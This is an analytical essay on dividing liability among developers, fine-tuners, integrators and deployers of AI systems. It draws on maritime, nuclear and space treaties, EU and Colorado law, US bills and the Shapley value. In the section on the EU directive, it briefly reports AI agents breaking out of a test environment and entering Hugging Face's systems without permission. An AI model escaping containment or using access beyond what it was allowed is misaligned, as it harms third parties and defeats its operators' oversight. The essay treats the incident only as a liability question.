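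The original ban on suing parties other than the owner was narrow, and the owner could still seek recourse from third parties. A 1992 protocol extended the protection to charterers, managers, operators and salvors, unless they caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. France's Court of Cassation applied that exception in 2012 to the oil company Total, over the tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in December 1999. The court found that Total had in effect chartered the ship but had lost its protection by acting recklessly. A separate international fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, pays victims when the owner's money runs out.

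The 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage makes the operator of a nuclear installation strictly liable and, with narrow exceptions, makes nobody else liable, so a victim cannot sue the company that made a defective valve. The operator can recover from that company only if a written contract provides for it, but it can also recover from an individual who intended the damage. The operator must also hold insurance or other financial security.

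Channelling gives victims one insured defendant whom they can easily identify. It also means only one firm has to insure the risk, instead of every supplier in the chain. Nuclear suppliers wanted channelling because a single accident could have bankrupted them. But victims then depend on one firm's solvency and the amount of its cover. If all claims in the triage case went to the integrator and were capped at 60 million, the patients would lose 40 million even though the developer and the deployer could have paid it.

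Picking the right firm is also harder in AI than in shipping or nuclear power. A tanker has one registered owner, and a nuclear plant has one licensed operator. The closest equivalent for the triage assistant is the integrator, since it put the product together and the patients' clinic knows its name. But a clinic might build its own assistant from open weights, so that there is no separate integrator, and a general chatbot may give medical advice that nobody designed it to give. A channelling statute would therefore need a public register and compulsory insurance before it could safely take away the patients' other claims.

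### Several responsible states without a treaty

The Liability Convention does not help a state if two foreign governments disable its hospitals with a jointly run AI system. That state must rely on the general law of state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as customary law. They apply only if a state has broken an international obligation. A state that launched a lawful system with due care might owe nothing, however much damage the system did.

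Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may invoke the responsibility of each. It cannot recover more in total than it lost, and a state that pays keeps any right of recourse it may have against the others. The article does not specify whether each state owes the whole loss or only a part. In its commentary, the Commission starts from the principle that a state is responsible for its own wrongful conduct, and warns against assuming that domestic rules on joint liability apply in international law.

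The position is different if one government only supplied the model and the other carried out the attack. Under Article 16, a state that aids another's wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful had it acted itself. The commentary limits this responsibility to the assistance, so the aiding state is responsible for the harm only to the extent that its assistance contributed to it. A government that sold a general model without knowing about the planned attack would not be responsible under this article. In space law, by contrast, a state that lends its launch site is liable for the whole loss on the ground, regardless of what it knew.

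The International Court of Justice has sometimes made one state pay in full. In 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. In 1949 it awarded Britain compensation for the loss, without reducing the sum to account for whoever had laid them. In *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992), the Court let Nauru sue Australia alone over mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared in the island's administration. Nauru and Australia settled before the Court could decide whether Australia owed the whole amount.

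The Court gave more guidance in its 2022 judgment on the reparations Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It said that when several actors' conduct leads to an injury, one of them may have to make full reparation in some situations, while in others the court should allocate part of the injury to each. This describes the uncertainty accurately, but a government deciding whom to pursue would want to know which approach applies to its case.

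Under the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper and colleagues, 2020), several states or international organisations share responsibility when they commit one or more wrongful acts that contribute to an indivisible injury. The injured party could then seek full reparation from each of them. This would suit AI well, because two states could contribute to one harm through separate wrongs. One might release a system without the safeguards that a treaty required, and the other might misuse it. But academics wrote the principles, which develop the law as well as restating it.

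The Court returned to the problem in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. It concluded that the ordinary rules can deal with harm to which nearly every state contributes, despite some governments' arguments that they could not. An injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of each state whose wrongful act damaged the climate system, and scientists can estimate each state's total contribution to global emissions. The injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its own loss. The Court left it to later cases to decide how much any one state would owe.

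The opinion makes it harder for a state to escape responsibility by arguing that others also contributed to the harm. It is less helpful for dividing liability in an AI case, because the choices of a model developer and a deployer cannot be added up like tonnes of carbon dioxide. States that plan to build or run AI systems together would do better to include a rule like Article V in their agreement and expressly state the injured state's right to full compensation.

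### Colorado's allocation of fault

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Its liability section applies only to lawsuits that allege unlawful discrimination under state law, and it creates no new right to sue.

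In such a lawsuit, the court assigns each developer and deployer its share of the fault. The section's title includes the words "no joint and several liability", but under its text the section creates no such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". Since 1986, Colorado has limited most defendants' liability in injury cases to their own percentage of the fault, apart from those who deliberately pursue a common plan to commit a wrong. Whether a rejected job applicant could collect full damages from one firm will depend on how courts read the older discrimination statutes.

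A developer is liable under the section only to the extent that the deployer used the technology in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Any one of these satisfies the test, so a developer whose licence forbids medical use would still be exposed to liability if its sales staff marketed the model to hospitals. A developer that foresaw the use but did nothing to encourage it would not be liable.

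The definition of a developer also excludes a company that supplied a component if someone built that component into a covered system without the company's actual knowledge. It excludes an earlier developer if an unaffiliated firm modifies the system in a way that changes its intended use. In the triage case, the base-model developer could argue that the fine-tuner made such a change. The fine-tuner would probably count as a developer itself, since it deliberately turned a general model into one for sorting patients.

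The definitions and most of the duties do not apply to health care providers covered by the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions. The exemption does not list the liability section, so that section seems to apply to a clinic even though the definition of "deployer" does not. A court would have to decide what the legislature meant.

### Joint liability under the EU product directive

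*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026; a correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites a recital under which developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

If two or more operators are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the injured person hold them jointly and severally liable. Article 15 prevents them from limiting or excluding that liability towards the injured person by contract. Article V of the space treaty gives an injured state the same protection. An operator that has paid may seek recourse from the others under national law.

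Under the directive, the triage assistant's integrator is liable as the manufacturer of the product, including for a defective component that it chose to build in. The base-model developer and the fine-tuner are liable as component manufacturers if their own component was defective and made the product defective. Each can avoid liability by proving that the defect was due to the integrator's design or instructions. The clinics are usually outside the directive, because a business that only uses a product is not one of its "economic operators". They could be covered if they built the assistant for their own use, or if they substantially modified it outside the manufacturer's control and then put it into service.

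The patients could therefore claim the full 100 million from the integrator if the assistant was defective. Under Article 13, the integrator could not reduce its liability by arguing that the clinics had too few staff to check the rankings. It could try to recover part of the money from the clinics afterwards, if national law allowed. The patients could also sue the clinics for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

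The harms that the two laws cover barely overlap.

| | Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unlawful discrimination in important decisions | Death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work |
| Who may be liable | Developers and deployers | Manufacturers, component makers, some modifiers, importers and certain other suppliers |
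| What each may owe | A share based on relative fault, unless existing law allows joint liability | The whole loss |

A patient in Colorado whose treatment came too late would have to use ordinary negligence or product liability law, because the delay was not discrimination. The new section would apply if the assistant had ranked patients lower because of their ethnicity. In the EU, discrimination alone would not support a claim under the directive, but the patient could claim if a defective product had also injured them. Colorado has not rejected joint liability for dangerous AI, nor has the EU adopted it for all AI harm.

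The directive also leaves out businesses that suffer losses, since only natural persons have a right to compensation. That gap became more visible in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without permission. About 1,200 agents had broken out of a test environment, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The victim of such an incident would have to seek compensation outside the directive, because Hugging Face is a company, the data at stake were presumably professional, and a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

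### The European dispute over AI liability rules

A second EU law might have filled part of the gap. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have eased the evidence requirements for claimants, let courts ask AI providers to produce evidence, and had courts presume causation under some conditions. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. That December, Bertuzzi's (2025) *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* reported that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had voted overwhelmingly not to take the Commission to court over the withdrawal.

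The argument resumed in a Strasbourg debate on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that AI firms should be responsible for the harm they cause, just as a manufacturer is when its phone charger explodes. She wants a new law that also covers testing and development, which would include cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

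Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. She also argued that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology work, had made a similar case at a summit in Dublin a week earlier. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that she has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

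The Commission gave a more practical reason for withdrawing the directive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that the Commission had supported it, but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He said the AI Act and the revised product liability rules covered certain aspects of liability.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave Soares's publication the best answer to the claim that the Act is enough when he said that a fine punishes a company but does not compensate the person the company harmed. Kokalari's point about competitiveness supports keeping new duties light, but it does not settle who should pay a victim under the existing ones. The withdrawn directive, however, was mainly about proving fault and causation. Reviving it would help the triage patients establish that a firm was liable, but they would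 still need a separate rule to determine whether that firm owed the whole 100 million.

### The proposals in the US Congress

American senators are having a similar argument about hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Under the bill, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

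Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The developer's test in 葉's account is closer to ordinary carelessness, which would be easier for a victim to prove than recklessness. Under either test, the developer and the firm using its system could both be liable for a single break-in, and the victim would need to know whether it could collect the whole loss from one of them.

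At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product and that people who make one recklessly should pay for the damage. He told the hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the senators' other main reason for imposing liability, which is that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks.

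Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing were more worried about competition with China. Rick Scott said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst said it must not fall behind. President Trump has also urged restraint on regulation, and the day before the hearing the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from AI executives. Those commitments may reduce the number of incidents, but a company cannot use them to collect compensation when an agent damages its systems.

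Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers already offer some accountability. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for people. He therefore encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. A developer would then have to pay for its agent's hacking even if it had taken every reasonable precaution against it. This proposal goes well beyond the Hawley–Murphy bill.

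Other bills cover harm more generally. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. Hawley compares the bill to parents' right to sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures a child (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*). Grounds for suing a developer include defective design and failure to warn, according to the committee's summary. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) notes that the bill would cover a wide range of harm, including emotional distress and some kinds of "distortion of a person's behavior", and that AI companies' free speech protections are legally unclear. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls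 out AI liability proposal*).

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead keep doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI legally responsible for checking its output, and would require developers to publish their models' specifications, according to PYMNTS. Lummis argues that the specifications would let professionals make informed choices about their tools, and that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for their own advice.

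That argument is persuasive when a lawyer files a brief without reading it, but much weaker for the triage assistant, whose integrator decided when to call in a nurse. A nurse cannot check a ranking that never reaches her, and a published specification would not tell the clinic which patients the assistant had wrongly told to wait. A statute that moves claims towards the professional should do so only for output that a professional had the chance to review.

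## Setting each participant's share

Injured people who have collected their whole loss from one participant have no reason to care who bears the cost in the end, but the participant that paid them does. Suppose a court with fuller evidence than before sets the fault shares in the triage case at 40 per cent for the base-model developer, 20 for the fine-tuner, 30 for the integrator and 10 for the deployer. If the patients collect all 100 million from the integrator, it has paid 70 million more than its share and will want that money back.

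### Claiming contribution

The right to contribution normally depends on an overpayment. Under the Maritime Conventions Act 1911, when people are killed or injured in a collision between ships, the owners of one ship who have paid more than its proportion of the fault may recover the excess from the owners of the others. Under such a rule, an integrator that had paid the patients only 25 million could not claim, because its own share is 30 million. Article V of the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* gives the right to any launching State that "has paid compensation for damage", without requiring an overpayment, so a state that has paid only part of the loss may also be able to claim.

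The integrator can claim only from firms that were themselves liable to the patients, and only for each firm's share. It must claim 40 million from the developer, 20 million from the fine-tuner and 10 million from the deployer. It can't collect all 70 million from the developer, although the patients could have. Under the 1911 Act, a payer cannot recover a sum that the injured people could not have recovered themselves. If a similar rule applied to the triage case and a statute capped the clinics' liability to patients at 5 million, the integrator could recover only 5 million from the deployer.

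The court can set the shares during the injured party's lawsuit. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law for American states that the Michigan Supreme Court (1994) quotes, requires the judgment to state each party's "equitable share of the obligation". A firm that took no part in that lawsuit can usually dispute the findings, so the payer may have to prove its case again in a second lawsuit.

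The deadline for a participant who has paid to claim contribution from the others should run from the date of payment. The 1910 treaty on ship collisions, printed in HMSO's *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913), gives injured parties two years from the collision to sue. A party that has paid has one year from the date of payment to claim contribution. If both periods ran from the collision, an injured party could sue on the last day and leave the payer no time to claim. The space treaty sets a deadline for claims by injured states but none for claims between launching states.

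### After one participant settles

Participants often settle at different times. Suppose the developer pays the patients 10 million and they release it from the claim. Assume for now that the fine-tuner can pay its share. The law must determine how much the patients can still collect from the other three firms.

A fixed credit reduces the patients' claim by the amount the developer paid, while a proportionate credit reduces it by the developer's share of the loss, regardless of what it paid. The table shows the results, in millions, for a cheap settlement and an expensive one.

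| Developer pays | Type of credit | The other three owe | Patients receive in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fixed | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | Proportionate | 60 | 70 |
| 55 | Fixed | 45 | 100 |
| 55 | Proportionate | 60 | 115 |

With a fixed credit, if the developer settles for less than its share, the other firms pay the difference. In the first row, they owe 90 million although they bear 60 per cent of the fault. When California's Supreme Court adopted a fixed credit in 1978, Justice Clark warned in dissent that the amount a party pays could end up "in inverse relation to fault" (*American Motorcycle Assn v Superior Court*, on Cetient). Legislatures try to prevent the worst bargains by requiring good faith. One Michigan statute, quoted in an opinion on Justia, also sets the credit at the amount stated in the release or the amount paid, whichever is greater.

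A proportionate credit makes the patients bear the risk of settling for too little. The model law uses this method, according to Settling Cases' *Section 3.16 Conflicts Between the Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act* (2014), and Iowa's Supreme Court applied it in Syfert's *Thomas v. Solberg* (1989). The method also requires the court to assess the fault of a firm that has left the case. The remaining firms have an incentive to exaggerate that firm's fault, and the patients have to argue that it was small.

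Either way, the settlement has to free the developer from contribution claims, or the developer would gain little by settling. Injured people who cannot see the firms' records can't reliably estimate the developer's share when they settle, so a fixed credit is safer for them, provided a judge checks the settlement amount.

Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so no credit for other firms' settlements is necessary. In *Roland v. Bernstein* (1991), an Arizona appeals court refused to let a defendant benefit from other defendants' settlements.

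If the injured party was partly at fault and has already settled with one participant, the amount still owed depends on which deduction the court makes first. Suppose the injured party was 20 per cent at fault for a loss of 100 million and settled for 30 million. Deducting the settlement first leaves 70 million, which the 20 per cent reduction for fault lowers to 56 million. Reducing the loss for fault first leaves 80 million, and deducting the settlement lowers that to 50 million. Arizona's Supreme Court considered this question in *Shelby v. Action Scaffolding, Inc* (Corcoran, 1992), after a lower court had deducted the settlement first. Legislators can avoid the dispute by specifying the order in a statute.

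### Choosing a measure

Participants can set their own shares by contract. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) regard the division between an AI developer and a deployer as mainly a matter for the two to negotiate. If the firms have no agreement, a court needs another way to set their shares.

Equal division is the easiest measure to apply, because the court only has to count the participants. But adding a fifth participant to the triage case would reduce every other firm's share from 25 to 20 per cent, even if the fifth had done almost nothing wrong. Several American states have moved away from equal shares. For example, the Alaska Legislature considered a bill in the mid-1980s to replace them with shares based on fault.

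Courts now usually divide liability in negligence cases by relative fault. In 1978, the majority of California's Supreme Court let one wrongdoer recover part of what it had paid from another on this basis, according to the opinion archived on SCOCAL. But "fault" can mean how badly a party behaved or how much its behaviour contributed to the harm. Teare explains in *Apportionment of Liability for Damage Caused by Two or More Vessels* that English courts dividing ship-collision losses at first considered only what each ship's fault had caused, and began to consider blameworthiness as well in the mid-1960s, more than 50 years after the statute governing these cases took effect.

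Suppose that, in an AI case, the integrator skipped a cheap test it knew was important, but the test would have prevented only a few delays. The developer made an understandable mistake that caused most of them. The integrator would bear the larger share if the court looked mainly at blame, but the developer would if the court looked mainly at cause. A statute can guide the court by listing factors. Those in Minnesota's hazardous waste statute include a party's involvement, care, knowledge of the danger and cooperation with officials.

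Causal contribution can be used to divide a loss even when nobody was at fault, which makes it useful under strict liability. Bruno Deffains describes the French approach in a foreword to a 2022 reprint of *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez 2016). If some participants were at fault, their shares depend on the gravity of the fault and its causal role. If none was, the shares depend on causal role alone, and the participants pay equally if causal role cannot settle the shares.

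A different problem arises when only one of several firms caused the harm and nobody can tell which. American courts have sometimes divided such losses by each producer's market share. Suppose a clinic sends patients' questions to three interchangeable models and keeps no record of which one answered. A court could divide the loss by the proportion of questions each model handled. Deffains notes that the judge knowingly makes an innocent firm pay something. Dividing by probability at least makes a firm that answered 2 per cent of the questions pay less than one that answered 90 per cent.

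A court could also consider each firm's ability to prevent the harm. The integrator's share would rise if changing one setting would have sent more patients to a nurse. But the deployer can nearly always prevent harm by switching the product off, so the court would have to ask which precautions were reasonable. Otherwise the deployer, as the last firm in the chain, would pay for almost everything.

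Benefit received is a better basis for funding a compensation scheme in advance than for dividing a loss that particular failings caused. Dividing the loss by benefit would be easier to administer, since contracts and accounts show who earned what, and it seems fair that a firm taking 60 per cent of the revenue should bear 60 per cent of the loss. However, a base-model developer may earn only a small fee from each of thousands of products, so it would pay very little for a serious flaw in all of them. A public clinic earns no profit from the assistant, so there would be no profit on which to base its share.

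In most AI cases, a sensible default is to divide liability by relative fault, considering both blame and causal role. If liability is strict and nobody was at fault, the court should use causal role alone. It should divide liability equally only if it cannot establish the participants' causal roles.

### The ship-collision treaty of 1910

States had already agreed on a similar default for ships. Under Article 4 of the 1910 treaty, ships at fault share liability in proportion to their degrees of fault. If those degrees cannot be established, or the faults appear equal, the ships share liability equally. Rares notes in *The Collision Convention 1910* that most maritime nations adopted the treaty's rules during the twentieth century, by legislation or through their courts.

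Under the treaty, the owner of damaged cargo can collect from each ship only that ship's share, while people who are injured, or the families of those killed, can collect the whole loss from any ship at fault. Only claims for injury or death can make one ship pay more than its share, so the treaty's right of contribution applies to those payments.

Under this scheme, each party bears its own loss if the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt. The ships share liability equally only when both were at fault and the court cannot measure each ship's share of the fault. Irish Statute Book's *Maritime Conventions Act, 1911* (1911) has the same default of equal division and adds that a ship owes nothing for damage to which its fault did not contribute.

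### The gap in Article V

Article IV of the space treaty, which covers collisions that harm a third state, closely resembles the 1910 rule. The states whose objects collided share the cost according to how much each was at fault, or equally if that cannot be established.

Article V, on joint launches, contains no rule for setting each participant's share. Pedrazzi expects a "claim for indemnification" to follow the agreement between the launching States, but they may not have made an agreement.

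Suppose the launch of an Italian satellite from Baikonur fails and causes 90 million of damage in Mongolia, which collects the whole sum from Kazakhstan. Investigators attribute two thirds of the fault to a leaking tank on the satellite and one third to Russian controllers. The three launching States have no agreement, and Kazakhstan supplied only the territory. A tribunal could interpret Article V in several ways.

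| Reading of Article V | What Kazakhstan could recover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Apply Article IV's measure by analogy | 60 million from Italy and 30 million from Russia | Article IV limits its measure to its own cases |
| Divide equally | 30 million from each | A state that did nothing wrong bears a third |
| Read "indemnification" as repayment in full | 90 million | The words do not divide the cost between Italy and Russia |
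| Use the "justice and equity" test in Article XII | Whatever the tribunal considers fair | Article XII is about compensating the injured state |
| Leave the shares to negotiation | Whatever the others agree to pay | The right to claim may be worth nothing |

The case against applying Article IV by analogy is that its drafters expressly limited its rule for dividing liability to joint liability under that article. They included a default there but not in Article V, so they may have wanted co-launchers to negotiate their shares. Equal division also has some support, because liability for damage on the ground does not depend on fault and many legal systems divide joint debts equally unless there is a reason not to.

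Full repayment is the least convincing reading, because if Italy had paid Mongolia first, it could have demanded the entire 90 million from its partners despite bearing most of the fault. The treaty expressly creates a right to claim, which is hard to reconcile with leaving everything to negotiation.

The treaty is probably best read as dividing the cost by fault, or equally if nobody was at fault. It uses that method for the most similar problem, as does the widely adopted treaty on ship collisions. The comparison is imperfect, because the owners of colliding ships are usually strangers and pay only if they were at fault, whereas co-launchers are partners and pay for damage on the ground regardless. But a tribunal can still compare the co-launchers' fault when dividing the cost, even though Mongolia did not have to prove any. New launch treaties should state this rule as the default so that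 nobody has to rely on an analogy.

The Claims Commission might not be able to resolve the dispute. The treaty creates it to decide whether a launching State owes compensation to a state that suffered damage, and how much. Kazakhstan's claim against Italy and Russia is instead based on compensation it paid. A commission could comment on the launchers' fault while deciding Mongolia's claim, but the treaty does not expressly assign it the task of setting their shares under Article V.

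The way commission members are appointed also suits such a dispute poorly. If Mongolia brings all three launching States before one commission, they must jointly appoint a single member, although their interests conflict over who should pay. If they fail to appoint one, the chairman sits alone. The launching States could avoid these problems by agreeing to separate arbitration.

### The Environsat dispute

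Meredith's fictional case in *Manfred Lachs Space Law Moot Court Competition 1996* (1996) raises this problem. Parlivia's Ministry of Industry bought a launch for its satellite, Environsat, from a joint venture based in the Pleasant Islands. One of the venture's owners came from Californium, and the other, a company named Enerkru, came from Ukrastan. The rocket launched from Patalia.

The rocket put the satellite into the right orbit, but its second stage stayed dangerously close. An Enerkru programmer had set the thrusters to fire after 1.2 million seconds instead of 120, and by then the batteries were dead. About three months after the launch, leftover fuel made the stage explode, and 35 days later a fragment disabled Environsat. Parlivia claimed 90 million dollars for the satellite, 50 million for the launch and 20 million for lost revenue. The four other states had no agreement on how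 to share any liability.

The student brief for Parlivia argued that all four were jointly and severally liable. It accepted that Article IV did not apply directly but used it as evidence of how the drafters would have divided the cost. It combined this with the principles of justice and equity in Article XII to propose shares based on fault. It also suggested considering who could best bear the loss and the interest of the world community. Neither factor appears in the treaty, and using them would make the result much harder to predict.

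Suppose the court awards only the 90 million for the satellite and Parlivia collects it from Patalia. Under equal division, Patalia recovers 22.5 million from each of the other three states and bears 22.5 million itself. If the court instead divides by fault, it might assign 60 per cent to Enerkru's coding error and 40 per cent to the joint venture's failure to test the code. Patalia then recovers the full 90 million, because Ukrastan owes 54 million for Enerkru and the Pleasant Islands owe 36 million for the joint venture.

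The Pleasant Islands could object that the joint venture only acted for its two owners. The brief itself argued that a court should look through the company to the firms behind it. If they owned it equally, each owner's state would take on half of the 36 million. Ukrastan would then owe 72 million, Californium 18 million and the Pleasant Islands nothing. A court that divides liability by fault must therefore also decide which state is responsible for whose fault. The same question would arise if the triage developer and integrator had set up a joint company to fine-tune the model.

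The brief was also weak because Parlivia's ministry bought the launch, which arguably made Parlivia a launching State too. The brief treated the rocket stage and the satellite as separate objects after they separated, which let it present the case as a collision. If a court counted Parlivia as a fifth participant liable for an equal share, each state's share of the 90 million would fall to 18 million, and Parlivia could recover only 72 million.

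### The Shapley value

Measuring causal contribution is difficult when two failings do more harm together than separately. Suppose that in the triage case the base model's overconfidence would have caused 10 million of harm if the fine-tuning had been sound, and the poor fine-tuning would have caused 20 million if the base model had been sound. Together they caused 100 million, and neither firm caused the extra 70 million by itself.

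Economists can divide such a loss with the Shapley value, a formula Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing what a group produces together. The calculation adds the failings one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one increases the harm. Dehez and Ferey applied the formula to jointly caused damage in *How to share joint liability* (2013) and related it to court decisions in a 2016 article.

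| Order | Added by the base flaw | Added by the fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base flaw first | 10 | 90 |
| Fine-tuning first | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 55 |

The developer's share is 45 million and the fine-tuner's is 55 million. With two firms, each pays for the harm it would have caused alone plus half of the extra harm.

For *n* firms, let *v*(*S*) be the harm that a group *S* of *s* firms would have caused without the others. Firm *i*'s share is the sum, over every group that includes it, of

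(*s* − 1)!(*n* − *s*)!/*n*! × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)].

The bracket is the harm that firm *i* adds to the group. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which firm *i* completes that group.

Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if no firm or group pays less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than the harm that would have disappeared without it. In the example, the developer must pay between 10 and 80 million, and the fine-tuner between 20 and 90 million. Even a court that does not adopt the formula can use these limits to identify a clearly unfair division. If the developer had to pay 85 million, it would be paying for 5 million of harm that would have happened without it.

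The formula also follows from three requirements. The shares must add up to the whole loss, firms with the same effects must pay the same, and a firm's payment must not fall if the harm it adds to each group stays the same or rises. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three. *Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2022) uses similar requirements to argue for the Shapley value when companies have fixed prices together.

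Harm that builds up in stages is easier to divide. Suppose a late diagnosis causes 30 million of harm. Because of the delay, a pharmacy has to dispense an emergency drug and gives too high a dose, adding 40 million. A hospital then treats the overdose incorrectly, adding another 30 million. The formula divides the harm from each stage equally among those whose failings were necessary for it. The party responsible for the late diagnosis pays all of the first 30 million, half of the 40 million and a third of the last 30 million, a total of 60 million. The pharmacy pays 30 million and the hospital 10 million.

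Courts can replace the equal split with one based on fault. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), a woman fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The Court of Appeal in England valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the harm from the fall and 25 per cent of the harm from the amputation, and the hospital trust for the other 75 per cent. The bank's share was therefore £81,947 and the trust's was £84,006. Ferey and Dehez show that this division matches a weighted Shapley value. They find the same method in the American Law Institute's guidance, which separates the parts of a loss by cause and then divides each part by responsibility.

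The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ferey and Dehez also show that, for harm of this kind, any unobjectionable division matches a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights. If the court had chosen 60 and 40 per cent, some set of weights would have matched that too. The formula provides limits and a starting point, but the judge still has to choose the weights.

It also requires evidence about events that never happened. With four firms, a court must estimate the harm for 14 hypothetical combinations of failings, as well as the one that occurred. That may be possible if engineers can rerun the system, but it is much harder if the outcome depends on how overworked nurses would have responded. For harm that builds up in stages, the court needs only one figure per stage.

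When every failing was necessary for any harm to occur, the formula gives equal shares. It then has the same weakness as equal division, because the result depends on how many firms the court counts. If the developer and the fine-tuner were each responsible for a necessary failing, the developer would pay half. If the fine-tuner had split its work between two subsidiaries, each responsible for a necessary failing, the developer would pay a third.

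Shares are also difficult to set when the base flaw alone or the fine-tuning alone would have caused the whole 100 million, because each firm can argue that its own failing made no difference. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the formula to such cases. When the two firms' failings are interchangeable, each pays half. However, no division can satisfy the limits described above, because they would require each firm to pay at least 100 million, and the injured party can recover only 100 million in total.

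The Shapley value is therefore most useful when engineers can test combinations of components and find that some failings made others worse. It is unlikely to be worth the expense in an ordinary claim, where a judge can divide liability by fault more cheaply. Ferey and Dehez also acknowledge that a fair division after the harm may not give firms the best incentives to prevent it.

### When one participant cannot pay

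After one participant has paid the injured party, another may be unable to pay its share. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, Staniforth (1983) decided how a California court should divide the unpaid share. A jury had awarded 1.5 million dollars to two plaintiffs who were not at fault. It had assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the hospital, 40 per cent to Dr Lurie and 50 per cent to Dr Schlossman, who then filed for bankruptcy. The hospital paid 500,000 dollars and Lurie paid 1 million.

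Lurie wanted to divide Schlossman's 750,000 dollars equally. That would have made the hospital's total 525,000 dollars, so it would have had no claim against Lurie. The court instead divided the missing sum in the ratio of the two solvent parties' fault, one to four. This made the hospital's total 300,000 dollars and Lurie's 1.2 million, so Lurie owed the hospital 200,000 dollars. The court reasoned that equal division had no place in a system that based liability on fault. It also ordered the two to share anything they later recovered from Schlossman in the same ratio.

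Another California appeal court followed the decision a few months later. In *Lyly & Sons Trucking Co. v. State of California*, it explained that joint and several liability does not require the party that paid to bear an insolvent participant's share alone.

In the triage case, the fine-tuner owes 20 million and can pay only 4 million, so 16 million is uncollectible. The developer, integrator and deployer have fault shares of 40, 30 and 10 per cent, a ratio of four to three to one. Under the *Paradise Valley* rule, they therefore bear 8 million, 6 million and 2 million of the missing sum, respectively. Under equal division, each of the four firms owes 25 million, so the fine-tuner falls 21 million short and each of the others pays 7 million more. The table gives each firm's final cost in millions.

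| Rule | Developer | Fine-tuner | Integrator | Deployer | Patients receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 40 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 84 |
| Joint liability, shortfall divided by fault | 48 | 4 | 36 | 12 | 100 |
| Joint liability, equal division | 32 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 100 |
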